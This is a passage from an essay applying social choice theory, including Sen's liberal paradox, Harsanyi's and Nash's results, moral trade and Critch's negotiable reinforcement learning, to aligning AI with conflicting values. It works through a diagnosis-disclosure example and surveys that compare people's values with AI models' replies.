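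Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treated rights as limits on the options. People first exercise their rights, and society then chooses among the outcomes that are left. Prude declines the book and Lewd takes it, so "Lewd reads it" is the only outcome left, and their shared preference for another one no longer counts. This removes the contradiction by restricting the Pareto principle, but it assumes that everyone agrees on what is private. The economist M. J. Farrell made a similar proposal in 1976, under which choices within a person's private sphere are not social choices. Gotoh and colleagues quote his admission that where to draw the boundary would probably remain a major political issue. The diagnosis case is entirely a dispute about that boundary, since Fan's family-centred principle makes the mother's illness a family matter.

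A third approach, which Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura developed in 1992, describes rights as permitted moves in a game. Prude has the right to read or not, whatever he prefers, and everyone's moves together determine the outcome. This fits ordinary rights well, because many of them depend on what others do. In an example from Gotoh and colleagues, Ann is free to marry Edwin only if Edwin proposes.

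Describing rights this way does not remove the conflict. When the mother and son are each free to look or not, both look and both regret it. Gotoh and colleagues cite later proofs that several versions of the paradox recur in game form. Sen replied to Gaertner's group that everything depends on which moves a society permits. When a smoker and a non-smoker share a room, for example, the rules must specify whether the smoker may smoke or the non-smoker may forbid it. Gotoh and colleagues try to fill this gap by having people rank outcomes together with the procedures that produce them. They prove that, under certain conditions, a society can agree on a way of assigning rights that leaves each person in charge of purely personal matters such as sleeping posture, but someone still has to decide whether a scan is purely personal.

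Redefining freedom does not help much either. Philip Pettit's republican theory holds that people are free when nobody has the power to dominate them, which is close to Chenyang Li's worry about domination. List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* that freedom in this sense is formally very similar to Sen's minimal liberalism and leads to a version of the same paradox.

### Whose preferences get discounted

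Sen's solution, which Suzumura developed further, changes which preferences count. A liberal person, as Sen and Suzumura use the term, asks society to count only those of his or her preferences that are compatible with what other people want in their own protected spheres. One such person is enough to resolve the book example. If Lewd asks the planner to disregard his wish that Prude should read the book, the third step fails, the circle breaks, and Lewd reads the book instead of Prude.

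This does favour the liberal side. When the mother and son both discount their wish to spare the other, each is left only with the wish to see their own result, so they get the outcome that individual rights would have produced anyway. The calculation then omits their concern for each other, which a family-centred view would regard as the most valuable part. Sen can reply that people discount their own preferences voluntarily. That is a fair answer for those who choose to do it, but families who refuse still face the paradox.

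One could equally favour the other side. Hillinger and Lapham argued that liberalism makes no general case for individual choice when the choice affects other people's welfare. Sen (1971), in a reply also called *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, objected that such a liberalism protects a person's freedom only when nobody else minds, and called it an "empty box". What the mother learns deeply affects her children, so on Hillinger and Lapham's reading she would have no claim to hear it.

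Discounting leaves room for some family-centred concerns. The children may want to sit with their mother when she hears the news, and if she wants them there, that wish does not conflict with her protected sphere. But the rule discounts their wish that she never hear it. A hospital using this rule could honour much of what families ask for, but only after sorting their requests by a liberal test.

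### Rankings in preference training

Preference training also turns many people's judgements into one ranking. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Sen's theorem to this process, treating the raters as voters and the model's possible outputs as candidates. A rater might have a private preference that deserves protection, such as not wanting to encounter certain stereotypes. Mishra argues that a training procedure that accepts any preferences and follows the raters whenever they all agree can protect such preferences for at most one rater. He recommends that developers publish their rule for combining ratings and build models for particular groups instead of one model for everybody.

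His worked example fails as printed because it does not produce a circular ranking. Two raters rank three statements: that a political party is fascist, that it is not fascist, and that its agenda is complicated. One ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist". The other ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Both rank "complicated" above "fascist", and under the second rater's right, "not fascist" ranks above "complicated". The combined order is therefore "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist".

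The theorem holds despite the bad example, but Mishra overstates what it implies. He concludes that any model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect, whereas Sen proved only that some combinations of preferences produce a conflict. An assistant that talks to each patient separately doesn't have to give them all the same answer, so it can follow each patient's own wishes. Sen's conflict then arises only if patients care what the assistant tells other people, as relatives often do.

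Later work examines the rules developers use to combine preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that ordinary preference training implicitly combines raters' views by the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. Ge and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that common methods of learning a reward can fail to respect even a unanimous preference. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues urged developers to choose their voting rule deliberately.

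Mishra also uses Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem. It shows that, with three or more options, no method based only on rankings can at once handle every combination of rankings, produce a consistent overall ranking, respect unanimity, compare any two options without regard to the others, and avoid having a dictator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem also applies to reconciling conflicting rankings of values. If only the rights view and the harmony view are being combined, a method that met the other conditions would have to follow the same view whenever the two disagree. One way to avoid this is to record how strongly each view favours each option, as well as the order.

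### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi used such information in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He was combining the interests of different people, but the mathematics also works for two sets of values. Let U1 be a policy's score on the rights view and U2 its score on the harmony view. Harsanyi's theorem needs three assumptions:

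- Each view ranks all policies, and all gambles between them, so consistently that a gamble is worth the average of its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Economists call this expected utility.
- The agent that has to choose, which could be an AI model or a hospital board, ranks policies and gambles in the same consistent way. Everyone uses the same probabilities, and the result can fail when their beliefs differ.
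- The agent is indifferent between policies that score the same on both views, and it always prefers a Pareto improvement.

It follows that the agent ranks policies by a weighted sum:

U = w1·U1 + w2·U2

Both weights are positive. One could add a constant, but it would never affect a choice.

The third assumption means that the agent's score for a policy can depend only on U1 and U2. The other two imply that a fifty-fifty gamble is worth the midpoint of its two outcomes, both on each view and for the agent. So whenever one pair of U1 and U2 scores lies halfway between two other pairs, the agent's score for it must lie halfway between the agent's scores for those pairs. A weighted sum has this property, unlike a curved formula.

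Suppose instead that an agent tries to be fair by rating every outcome at the lower of its two scores. In the scores invented earlier for the diagnosis case, always telling the patient gets 8 for rights and 3 for harmony, so the agent rates it 3. Letting the family decide gets 2 and 8, so the agent rates it 2 and values a coin toss between the two policies at their average, 2.5. Now suppose that telling the woman her illness is serious, but not how long she has to live, would score 4 on both views. The agent chooses this over the coin toss, even though the coin toss is better on both views, averaging 5 for rights and 5.5 for harmony.

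### The exchange rate in the diagnosis case

The two weights fix an exchange rate between rights and harmony, which the agent's choices imply even if nobody writes it down. If the implied rate changes from case to case, the agent may do worse by both views than it could have. Suppose an assistant gives up one point of harmony for one point of rights in one kind of case, but refuses to give up one point of harmony for five points of rights in another kind that is equally common. Reversing both decisions would gain four points of rights with no loss of harmony.

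For the diagnosis case, let w be the weight on the rights view and 1 − w the weight on the harmony view. Letting the family decide scores 2w + 8(1 − w), or 8 − 6w. Asking each patient in advance scores 8w + 6(1 − w), or 6 + 2w. The two scores are equal at w = 0.25. Below that weight, letting the family decide scores higher, and above it, asking each patient does.

*Combined scores at different weights on the rights view*

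| Policy | w = 0.1 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tell the patient | 3.5 | 4.25 | 5.5 | 6.75 |
| Let the family decide | 7.4 | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Ask in advance | 6.2 | 6.5 | 7 | 7.5 |

Asking in advance scores higher than always telling at every weight below 1, so a hospital can switch to asking without deciding how many points of rights a point of harmony is worth. It needs to decide that only to choose between asking and leaving the matter to the family. An agent that leaves the decision to the family gives up six points of rights for two of harmony, so it values a point of harmony at more than three points of rights.

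The 0.25 depends on the scoring scales, so it doesn't represent a quarter of the moral importance. If someone scored harmony out of 100 instead of 10, multiplying every harmony score by ten, the choice would flip at about 0.77, though nobody's values had changed. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they favour whichever view has the wider range of scores, and whoever designs the scales decides which one that is. Harsanyi's theorem implies that a rate must exist, but not what it should be or who should set it.

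### What it would cost to reject the assumptions

People who think that rights and harmony have no common measure will reject the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of policies. In their view, no single weight is correct, though some may be plainly unreasonable. If every reasonable weight on rights lies between 0.3 and 0.6, asking in advance comes out ahead at all of them, so the hospital can still choose it without settling on an exact figure. If the reasonable weights run from 0.2 to 0.5, the comparison with family decision has no answer, and the choice will depend on something else, such as a default setting or the habits of the staff.

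Leaving some comparisons open can also lead an agent to a worse option than the one it started with. Suppose a hospital asks patients in advance. Under the range from 0.2 to 0.5, it may switch to letting families decide, since neither policy is better. It may later switch to asking in advance with a badly run family meeting, since that policy is not worse than letting families decide. But this policy scores 8 for rights and only 5 for harmony, which makes it worse than the hospital's original policy, even though each switch was reasonable. The hospital can avoid this by keeping track of the policies it has given up, but then its choices depend on its history as well as the available options.

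A defender of rights might say instead that no amount of harmony can make up for violating a right. This view rejects an assumption of expected utility theory called continuity, which implies that a small enough risk of something terrible can be worth taking for a sure benefit. If rights take strict priority, harmony only breaks ties, such as the one between asking in advance and always telling. But a policy that scored 8.1 for rights and 0 for harmony would beat them both, and the slightest reduction in the risk of violating a right would outweigh any benefit to families. Since nearly every policy carries some such risk, harmony would almost never affect the choice.

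Most people who speak of absolute rights probably mean something milder. They would rule out certain acts, such as lying to the patient, and weigh everything else. This approach is workable, and the honesty floor that Kazeev and Phan propose is an example. But it requires deciding how likely a lie must be before the rule applies, and it cannot reconcile the two sides if each treats its own claim to final authority as absolute.

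The economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967, about fairness. When two parties have equally good claims to something that only one can have, tossing a coin seems better than giving it to either of them outright. Expected utility theory rules out this preference because a gamble can't be worth more than its best outcome. Diamond's view appeals to anyone who cares how a decision is made, as many advocates of harmony do. But an agent that values the toss above both results has a reason to toss again once the coin has landed, unless it counts having held a fair toss as part of the outcome.

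Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) question the whole framework in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79 per cent never define or describe values, 82 per cent use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 per cent rely on maximising utility in some form. They think this commits researchers to treating values as individual, unchanging and reducible to a single scale, whereas anthropologists find that what people value depends on their relationships and circumstances. For instance, a rater's choice between two replies would not show why the children want silence.

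Smart and colleagues' percentages describe only part of the field. Their sample consists of papers published up to 2024 that cite four influential works, three of them on preference training, which they acknowledge has maximisation built in. The readers who classified the papers agreed 84 per cent of the time on whether a paper used utility maximisation, but only 54 per cent of the time on whether it treated value as single or plural, so the charge that researchers in the field recognise only one kind of value is much less secure.

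The criticism is also a weaker objection to Harsanyi's formula than it may seem. The formula keeps rights and harmony as separate terms, so a pluralist who thinks they are different goods can use it. It rules out only the stronger view that nobody can compare the two. But if Smart and colleagues are right that values shift with circumstances, a developer cannot apply one set of scores to every family, and a weight that suited one hospital may be wrong for another. They recommend studying values in their cultural settings. These studies could well change the scores for the diagnosis case, perhaps by showing that families want something other than final authority, but they would not give the assistant a rule for cases where the new scores still conflict.

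## Models of compromise and moral trade

People who cannot agree on how to weigh rights against harmony may still be able to make a deal. Economists and philosophers have modelled such deals, and their models help explain when each side gains and which gains more.

### Why both sides can gain

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements competing to control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Whichever movement builds the first artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) gets everything it wants. Each movement rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0 and has an even chance of winning, so the contest is worth 50 to each.

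The two movements could instead agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on. Some of everything would survive. The ecologists might consider this about 60 per cent as good as winning, so each movement would get 60 per cent of the value of winning for certain, instead of an expected 50 per cent.

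The ecologists and the welfarists both gain because the ecologists care more about diversity and large animals than about the number of animals, while the welfarists care about how many animals suffer.

In general, an agreement can beat a winner-takes-all contest if the Pareto frontier, plotted with one side's score on each axis, bulges outward beyond the straight line between the two total victories. The contest's expected result is a point on that line, and its position depends on the odds of each side winning. On the curve that Tomasik uses, the ecologists score 100 − x²/100 when the welfarists score x. Raising the welfarists' score from 0 to 10 lowers the ecologists' score by only one point, but raising it from 90 to 100 lowers the ecologists' score by 19. Frontiers have this shape when each side can satisfy its most important concerns first.

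Some Pareto frontiers don't bulge outward, so compromise is no better than gambling on getting everything. If one faction wants only paperclips and another wants only staples, both made from the same metal, the first faction values a guaranteed two-thirds of the metal exactly as much as a two-thirds chance of getting all of it. Someone with increasing returns would rather fight. Tomasik gives the example of a person who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half the available matter gives this person only a quarter of the value, so they would prefer an even chance of getting all of it. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

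The diagnosis case has a favourable frontier. Suppose a country is about to vote on whether medical assistants must always tell patients their diagnosis or must leave that decision to families, and the polls are level. The vote is then equivalent to the coin toss in the earlier table, worth 5 on the rights view and 5.5 on the harmony view. Asking patients in advance is worth 8 and 6 respectively, so both campaigns should want to agree on that policy before the vote.

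Overconfidence could keep the campaigns from settling, and Tomasik gives it as one of the reasons compromise is rare. If each thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the rights campaign expects 6.8 from the vote and the family campaign expects 7. The rights campaign would still prefer asking in advance, but the family campaign would turn down a certain 6.

### Moral trade

In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that charities on opposite sides of an issue such as gun control should cancel out some of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that does this. He suggests this is because neither side wants to admit that its opponents use money just as effectively, and because some donors mainly want to show which side they are on.

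Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) developed the general idea that people with different moral views can each give up something that matters less to them in exchange for something that matters more. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill published by the research organisation Forethought, gives a small example. Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. Both think the world is better as a result, without either changing their moral views.

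Ord pointed out that such trades need two kinds of trust. Annie has to believe that Bob is recycling and that he would not have started without the trade. The second is harder to check because it concerns something that never happened.

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether, in the very long run, trade could produce an excellent future if only a minority of people aim at one. They are optimistic under certain conditions. The parties should value different things, or a "hybrid good" should satisfy both with the same resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could build a society whose members have plenty of both. The parties also need an easy way to find agreements and make them binding, which they expect advanced AI to provide. Power must be spread widely enough for people with minority views to have something to bargain with. Simple majority rule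 can prevent good trades, since a majority may ban something it barely cares about but a minority values highly.

Moral similarity can make trade harder. In another of their examples, Annie and Bob both think worship is very important, but they worship different deities and agree that no activity can honour both. Either could trade more easily with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

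The Forethought essay's main warning is about threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob is likely to think the world worse than it would have been without her. Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out, because people with good values may be less willing to make them and may lose most of their resources to people who do. If people carry out even a few threats, the harm could outweigh the gains from trade on any view that gives bad outcomes more weight than good ones. The essay says it does not study the problem in depth, and it doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

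A threat differs from a refusal to deal. A family that takes its mother out of a care home because it would rather nurse her itself is refusing to deal. A son who says he will stop visiting unless the staff keep quiet is making a threat, because he would prefer to visit. Likewise, a government might block an AI assistant because it considers the assistant harmful, or block a harmless one to extract a concession on something else, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

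### What rights and harmony can trade

Trade works best when the two sides have different priorities and can divide what they are bargaining over. Suppose rights advocates care most that a medical assistant never lies, and family advocates care most that nobody hears terrible news alone. The assistant could always refuse to lie but hold back a serious result for up to a day so that relatives can come. Each side gives up something it considers minor. They can also bargain over the length of the delay, who speaks first, and how much detail to give at once.

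A similar bargain might work for an AI system that moderates posts in a country with a history of communal riots. Civil-liberties groups may care most about protecting criticism of officials, while community leaders may care most about stopping false rumours that start violence. The system could leave criticism of officials alone and slow the spread of unverified reports of attacks for 48 hours. The bargain holds as long as the two kinds of post are distinct, but its rules conflict when an unverified report says the police carried out an attack, because that post belongs to both kinds.

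Absolute rights are much harder to trade. Someone who believes that no benefit can justify hiding a diagnosis cannot be compensated for giving up that principle. Research cited by Tomasik on such "sacred values" suggests that offering people money to give one up makes them less willing to compromise, but that they are more willing to concede one sacred value in return for another. A hospital that offered free parking to families who agreed to disclosure might therefore insult them, whereas they might seriously consider an offer to formally recognize the family's role in care.

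Trade is also difficult when people make claims about how everyone must live. A woman who wants only to run her own household by Confucian rules can easily reach an agreement with a neighbour who wants only to make his own medical decisions, because they can leave each other alone. But a liberal who thinks that no patient anywhere should be deceived loses something each time a distant hospital hides a diagnosis, so she will want something in return for leaving that hospital alone.

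Final authority over the patient's information resembles the case of the two deities because only one party can hold it. The sides can trade over timing, tone and who is present, which may cover most of what families and doctors quarrel about, but they have little to exchange over final authority itself.

Another difficulty is that Annie and Bob trade only their own behaviour, while an agreement between groups can also affect people outside them. If a patients' charity and a family association agree that assistants may hold back results for a day, patients who belong to neither group also have to wait. On the rights view, nobody else can make that concession for them. A hospital could let each patient opt out of the delay, but that would again give her the final decision.

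### How the fallback decides the settlement

When an agreement can benefit both sides, there are usually many such agreements, and the two sides disagree about which to choose. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Let d1 and d2 be the scores that the two sides would get if they reached no agreement, which is their fallback. Nash's solution is the option that gives the largest value of

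(U1 − d1) × (U2 − d2)

where neither side gets less than its fallback. In words, it maximises the product of the two sides' gains.

Nash derived this formula from four conditions. First, the sides never choose an option if another would be better for both. Second, if their positions are identical, they get the same. Third, removing options they would not have chosen doesn't change their choice. Fourth, changing the scale of one side's scores doesn't change their choice either. Weighted sums fail the fourth condition, but under Nash's formula, multiplying every harmony score by ten makes every product ten times larger, so the same option wins.

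The fallback has a large effect on the result. On Tomasik's curve, if the two movements have equal chances of winning, they settle at about 61 for the welfarists and 63 for the ecologists. If the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, the fallbacks become 20 and 80, and Tomasik puts the settlement at about 34 and 88. The welfarists lose more than 25 points, although neither the movements' values nor the available compromises have changed.

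The same thing happens in the diagnosis case. Suppose the two sides can agree to let the family decide (2, 8), to ask in advance (8, 6), or to hold a lottery between the two. If p is the chance of asking in advance, the lottery is worth 2 + 6p on the rights view and 8 − 2p on the harmony view.

*Product of the two gains under two different fallbacks*

| Chance of asking in advance | Rights, harmony | Fallback (2, 3) | Fallback (2, 6) |
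|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3.5, 7.5 | 6.75 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 5, 7 | 12 | **3** |
| 0.75 | 6.5, 6.5 | 15.75 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 8, 6 | **18** | 0 |

The fallback of 2 and 3 might describe a hospital that withdraws the assistant if the talks fail, leaving doctors and relatives to argue over every case. Both sides badly need an agreement, and the solution is to ask every patient in advance. Suppose a rival company then starts selling an assistant that follows relatives' instructions. Families can switch to it, so their fallback rises from 3 to 6, while the rights advocates' stays at 2. The solution becomes an even lottery worth 5 to the rights advocates and 7 to the families. To avoid tossing a coin at each patient's bedside, a hospital chain could draw lots to decide which half of its hospitals follows each rule.

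The families' fallback makes no difference until it is worth more than 4 points. Beyond that, each extra point reduces the chance of asking by a quarter, which lowers the rights view's score by 1.5 points. The families get this benefit even if they never use the rival assistant, as long as they could.

This calculation also produces the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. At a Nash settlement, the weight on each view is inversely proportional to its gain. The even lottery gives rights a gain of 3 and harmony a gain of 1, so a point of harmony counts three times as much as a point of rights. The weight on rights is therefore 0.25, the level at which the two policies had the same weighted sum. But this number comes from the market for medical assistants, not from any argument about what patients or families deserve.

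An agreement can therefore leave both sides better off than no agreement and still favor the side that could more easily do without it. Tomasik accepts this, writing that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power" and that he sees no way around it. He advises small movements that expect to grow not to settle too early, since they may get better terms later.

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival formula that gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. A stronger fallback helps the families under this formula too. With the fallback of 2 and 3, it gives a lottery worth about 6.3 and 6.6 instead of asking every patient. With the fallback of 2 and 6, it gives the same even lottery as Nash's. The outcome therefore depends on the formula as well as the fallback.

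One could replace the actual fallback with a fair one, such as what each side is entitled to without an agreement. A liberal would then start from the patient's right to know, and Fan would start from the family's authority. They would have to settle their original dispute before they could bargain.

### When the two sides expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. But rights advocates and family advocates often disagree about facts as well as values. For example, family advocates may expect patients to despair if told they are dying, while rights advocates may expect them to cope better than their relatives fear.

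Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out how a shared AI agent should behave when the parties it serves disagree. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, restated the result and tested a simple version of such an agent.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the idea with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer this arrangement, which is in effect a bet. A robot that maximises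 a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights cannot carry out the bet, and at least one of them will expect less from any such robot than from the bet.

The theorem says what the robot must do instead. A policy is Pareto-optimal by the principals' own beliefs if and only if, for some starting weights w1 and w2, the agent always chooses the action that maximises

w1 × P1 × E1 + w2 × P2 × E2

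Here P1 is the probability of the agent's observations so far under the first principal's beliefs, and E1 is the score the first principal would now expect from the action. P2 and E2 are the same for the second principal. So the agent judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs, and over time it gives more weight to whoever predicted the observations better.

The proof uses an imaginary hidden coin toss that decides at the start both whose beliefs about the world are true and whose values count. The odds of the toss are the starting weights. Every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the two principals' expected scores, which equals the agent's expected score in this imaginary world. As observations come in, the agent revises the odds by the ordinary rules of probability, and the revised odds become the new weights.

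For example, suppose rights advocates and family advocates share an assistant and start with equal weights of 0.5. The assistant follows patients who have heard bad news and finds that most are no more depressed three months later. The rights advocates had given this result a probability of 0.9, and the family advocates 0.3. Multiplying these by the starting weights gives 0.45 and 0.15, and dividing each by their sum, 0.6, gives new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A second result with the same probabilities would change the weights to 0.9 and 0.1.

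If the family advocates had forecast better by the same margin, the weight on rights would have fallen to 0.25 after one result and 0.1 after two. If the earlier scores stayed the same, the assistant would have become indifferent between the two policies after the first result and switched to letting families decide after the second.

Critch argues that a Pareto-optimal agent must shift weight toward whichever principal predicts better, a result he calls a little counterintuitive. It seems strange, for example, that predicting depression well should earn anyone more say over a moral question. But each principal expects to predict better than the other and so expects to benefit from the shift. If the agent never shifted its weights, both would generally expect to do worse than they could have. That is a good reason for two companies to sign such a contract, but a weaker one for a family, whose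 members may not think they were betting their authority on a study of depression.

The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and have stopped persuading each other. It does not specify the starting weights, so an agent that served one principal and ignored the other would satisfy it. Critch notes that it also does not account for how well each principal would do without an agreement. Principals could gain by misreporting their beliefs or exaggerating this fallback. Once the evidence arrives, the principal who loses out has a reason to break the contract.

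### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet on the cake, but only because they hold beliefs that cannot both be right. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) argues that policymakers should give no weight to this kind of agreement. He calls it spurious unanimity because people share a preference but have different reasons for it.

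Mongin argues against the Pareto principle itself, which requires a policymaker to follow any preference that everyone shares. He thinks people accept it because they confuse it with two better ideas. The first is that citizens' decisions, such as votes, are binding, but people sometimes vote for things they do not prefer. The second is that a policymaker should choose what is best for everyone, but a smoker can prefer to go on smoking even though stopping would be better for him. Mongin argues that preferences alone give a policymaker no reason to act, so the policymaker has to look at why people hold them.

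This is a simplified version of an example in Kurata and Nakamura's *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025). In one state of the world, a reform gives Ann 30 points and Bob loses 70. In the other, the reverse happens. Without the reform, both get 0. If each is 80 per cent sure that the state that favours them will occur, each expects to gain 10 points, so both support the reform. Yet whichever state occurs, one of them gains 30 points and the other loses 70.

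Asking patients in advance could win support in the same way. Rights advocates might back it because they expect nine in ten patients to ask for their own results, and family advocates because they expect nine in ten to leave everything to their children. A hospital that saw only the unanimous vote would think the policy served both sets of values, but the patients' answers would soon disappoint at least one side.

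Mongin's definition covers any difference in reasons, so it would also count against Rawls's overlapping consensus. That seems too strong, because people can join such a consensus for different reasons without future discoveries having to prove one of them wrong. Mongin's objection is much more convincing when the agreement depends on conflicting forecasts.

Mongin also proved a related theorem in 1995, which Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, credits to him and to earlier work by Hylland and Zeckhauser. Suppose people differ in both their values and their beliefs, and a planner wants one consistent set of values and one consistent set of probabilities. If the planner also follows every unanimous preference, as the Pareto principle requires, then under fairly general conditions the planner must adopt one person's preferences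 and ignore everyone else's. Critch's agent escapes this because it judges Alice's interests by Alice's forecasts and Bob's by Bob's, instead of using one set of probabilities for everything. This lets Critch keep the Pareto principle, which Mongin would give up.

Other economists have tried to weaken the principle that society should follow unanimous preferences. In 2016, Danan and colleagues proposed applying it only where people do not disagree about the value of the possible outcomes. Kurata and Nakamura apply this restriction to a different principle, which says that if nobody judges one policy at least as good as another, society should not do so either. They assume that each person considers a range of probabilities plausible and judges one policy at least as good as another only if it is so at every probability in the range. Without the restriction, society usually has to ignore some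 people's values, even if everyone considers the same range plausible. The restriction lets society count everyone's values, provided that whenever one plausible belief is taken from each person, society treats some weighted average of those beliefs as plausible too.

Nakamura keeps the ordinary Pareto principle and instead lets people regard some probability forecasts as more plausible than others. Even if people differ only slightly, the planner must still ignore somebody unless they all share at least one most plausible forecast.

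These results offer limited help with rights and harmony. Danan's restriction would let a hospital rely on unanimous support for a new painkiller, because everyone wants patients to be free of pain. But if the two sides value the likely outcomes of asking patients in advance differently, the restriction does not cover their unanimous support for doing so.

A hospital could still test whether that support is spurious. Before the policy starts, it could ask each side whether it would accept the policy if the other side's forecast came true. Rights advocates could probably say yes, because a patient who chooses to let her children handle everything has used her right. Family advocates might say no if they learned that nine in ten patients would ask for the results themselves. The hospital would then know that the family advocates' support depended on a prediction, and the two sides could bargain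 over what should happen if that prediction proved wrong.

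## Surveys of people's values and audits of AI models

Whether patients would ask for their own results or leave everything to their children is a factual question, and so is how much people differ between countries. Researchers have surveyed people's values for decades, and in the last few years they have asked AI models many of the same questions.

### What the World Values Survey measures

Researchers for the World Values Survey question representative samples of people in dozens of countries about every five years, in person, by telephone or online. The seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, had nearly 300 questions. For example, respondents say how important religion is in their lives and rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable divorce is.

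In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced the answers to two main dimensions. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion and custom, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy.

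Neither dimension measures individualism against collectivism. Self-expression is close to individualism, but the opposite end of its scale is concern with security rather than duty to the group. A woman who wants her son to make her medical decisions may be secure and believe that making them is a son's role.

### Differences between countries and within them

*Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (2002), by Daphna Oyserman, Heather Coon and Markus Kemmelmeier, pools the results of many earlier studies to test the common view that Americans are individualist and East Asians are collectivist. On average, European Americans scored higher on individualism and lower on collectivism than other groups. But they were not more individualist than African Americans or Latinos, and not less collectivist than Japanese or Koreans. Among the Asian groups, only the Chinese differed from European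 Americans by a large margin on both measures.

In *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (2011), Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz compared how much values vary between countries and within them, using three large sets of surveys, including World Values Survey data from 62 countries. Most of the variation was within countries. Across countries, people largely agreed on which values matter most, and they ranked both autonomy and close relationships high. The main exception was conformity, which includes obedience and honouring one's elders. People within a country agreed enough about its importance to suggest a shared culture. This exception complicates the diagnosis case, where the argument is over deference within the family.

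In a made-up example, country accounts for 10 per cent of the variation in how much people value family authority, and scores follow bell curves. One country is a standard deviation above the average country, and another is a standard deviation below it. If we compare a random person from each, the person from the less family-minded country will value family authority more about 32 times in 100. In those cases, an AI assistant that adapted to nationality would get the two people the wrong way round.

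### What people prefer in a chatbot's replies

People's general attitudes may not predict what they want from an AI model, so Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people to choose between replies. The researchers, most of them at Meta, had the polling company YouGov recruit 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and showed each participant 20 of them. Each prompt came with four replies: two that leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension, one that was balanced, and the default reply of Meta's Llama model.

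About 70 per cent of the prompts varied along Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions. The researchers excluded the default replies and scored each remaining choice 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if balanced, and 0 if traditional or survival-oriented. They then averaged each person's scores. In all five countries, most people scored near the middle, with a substantial share in every corner. Differences between the countries were small.

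A smaller preliminary study, with roughly 200 people per country, included individualism versus collectivism as one of four dimensions. The Inglehart–Welzel dimensions separated people's preferences more, so the researchers gave them most of the main survey. The preliminary samples were not representative, but the result suggests that, for everyday requests, people may disagree more about other things than about the individual versus the group.

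Some of the variation between individuals is noise. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if the prompts were evenly split. Someone who picked at random among the three scored replies would average below 0.3 or above 0.7 on a dimension about a quarter of the time. This noise cancels out in an average over 3,000 people, so the finding that countries barely differ is more reliable than any estimate of how much individuals differ.

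Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 AI models and had another model, GPT-4o, classify the replies. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner, and they matched only 41 per cent of people's scores. The researchers counted a person as matched if they scored at or above the models' lowest score on both dimensions. This inflates the figure by including people more secular or self-expressive than any of the models, though noise in people's scores may lower it. In French, Italian and Portuguese the models leaned in the same direction but less strongly, and in Hindi some of them gave more traditional and survival-oriented replies.

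This sameness affects what developers can learn from preference training. Raters usually choose among up to four of a model's replies. When Zhang and colleagues sampled replies in the usual way, only 15 per cent of the sets of four contained a traditional reply, and 30 per cent a survival-oriented one. Asking a single model for "four responses that represent diverse values" raised these shares to 60 and 53 per cent. They used this method to collect a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons for training.

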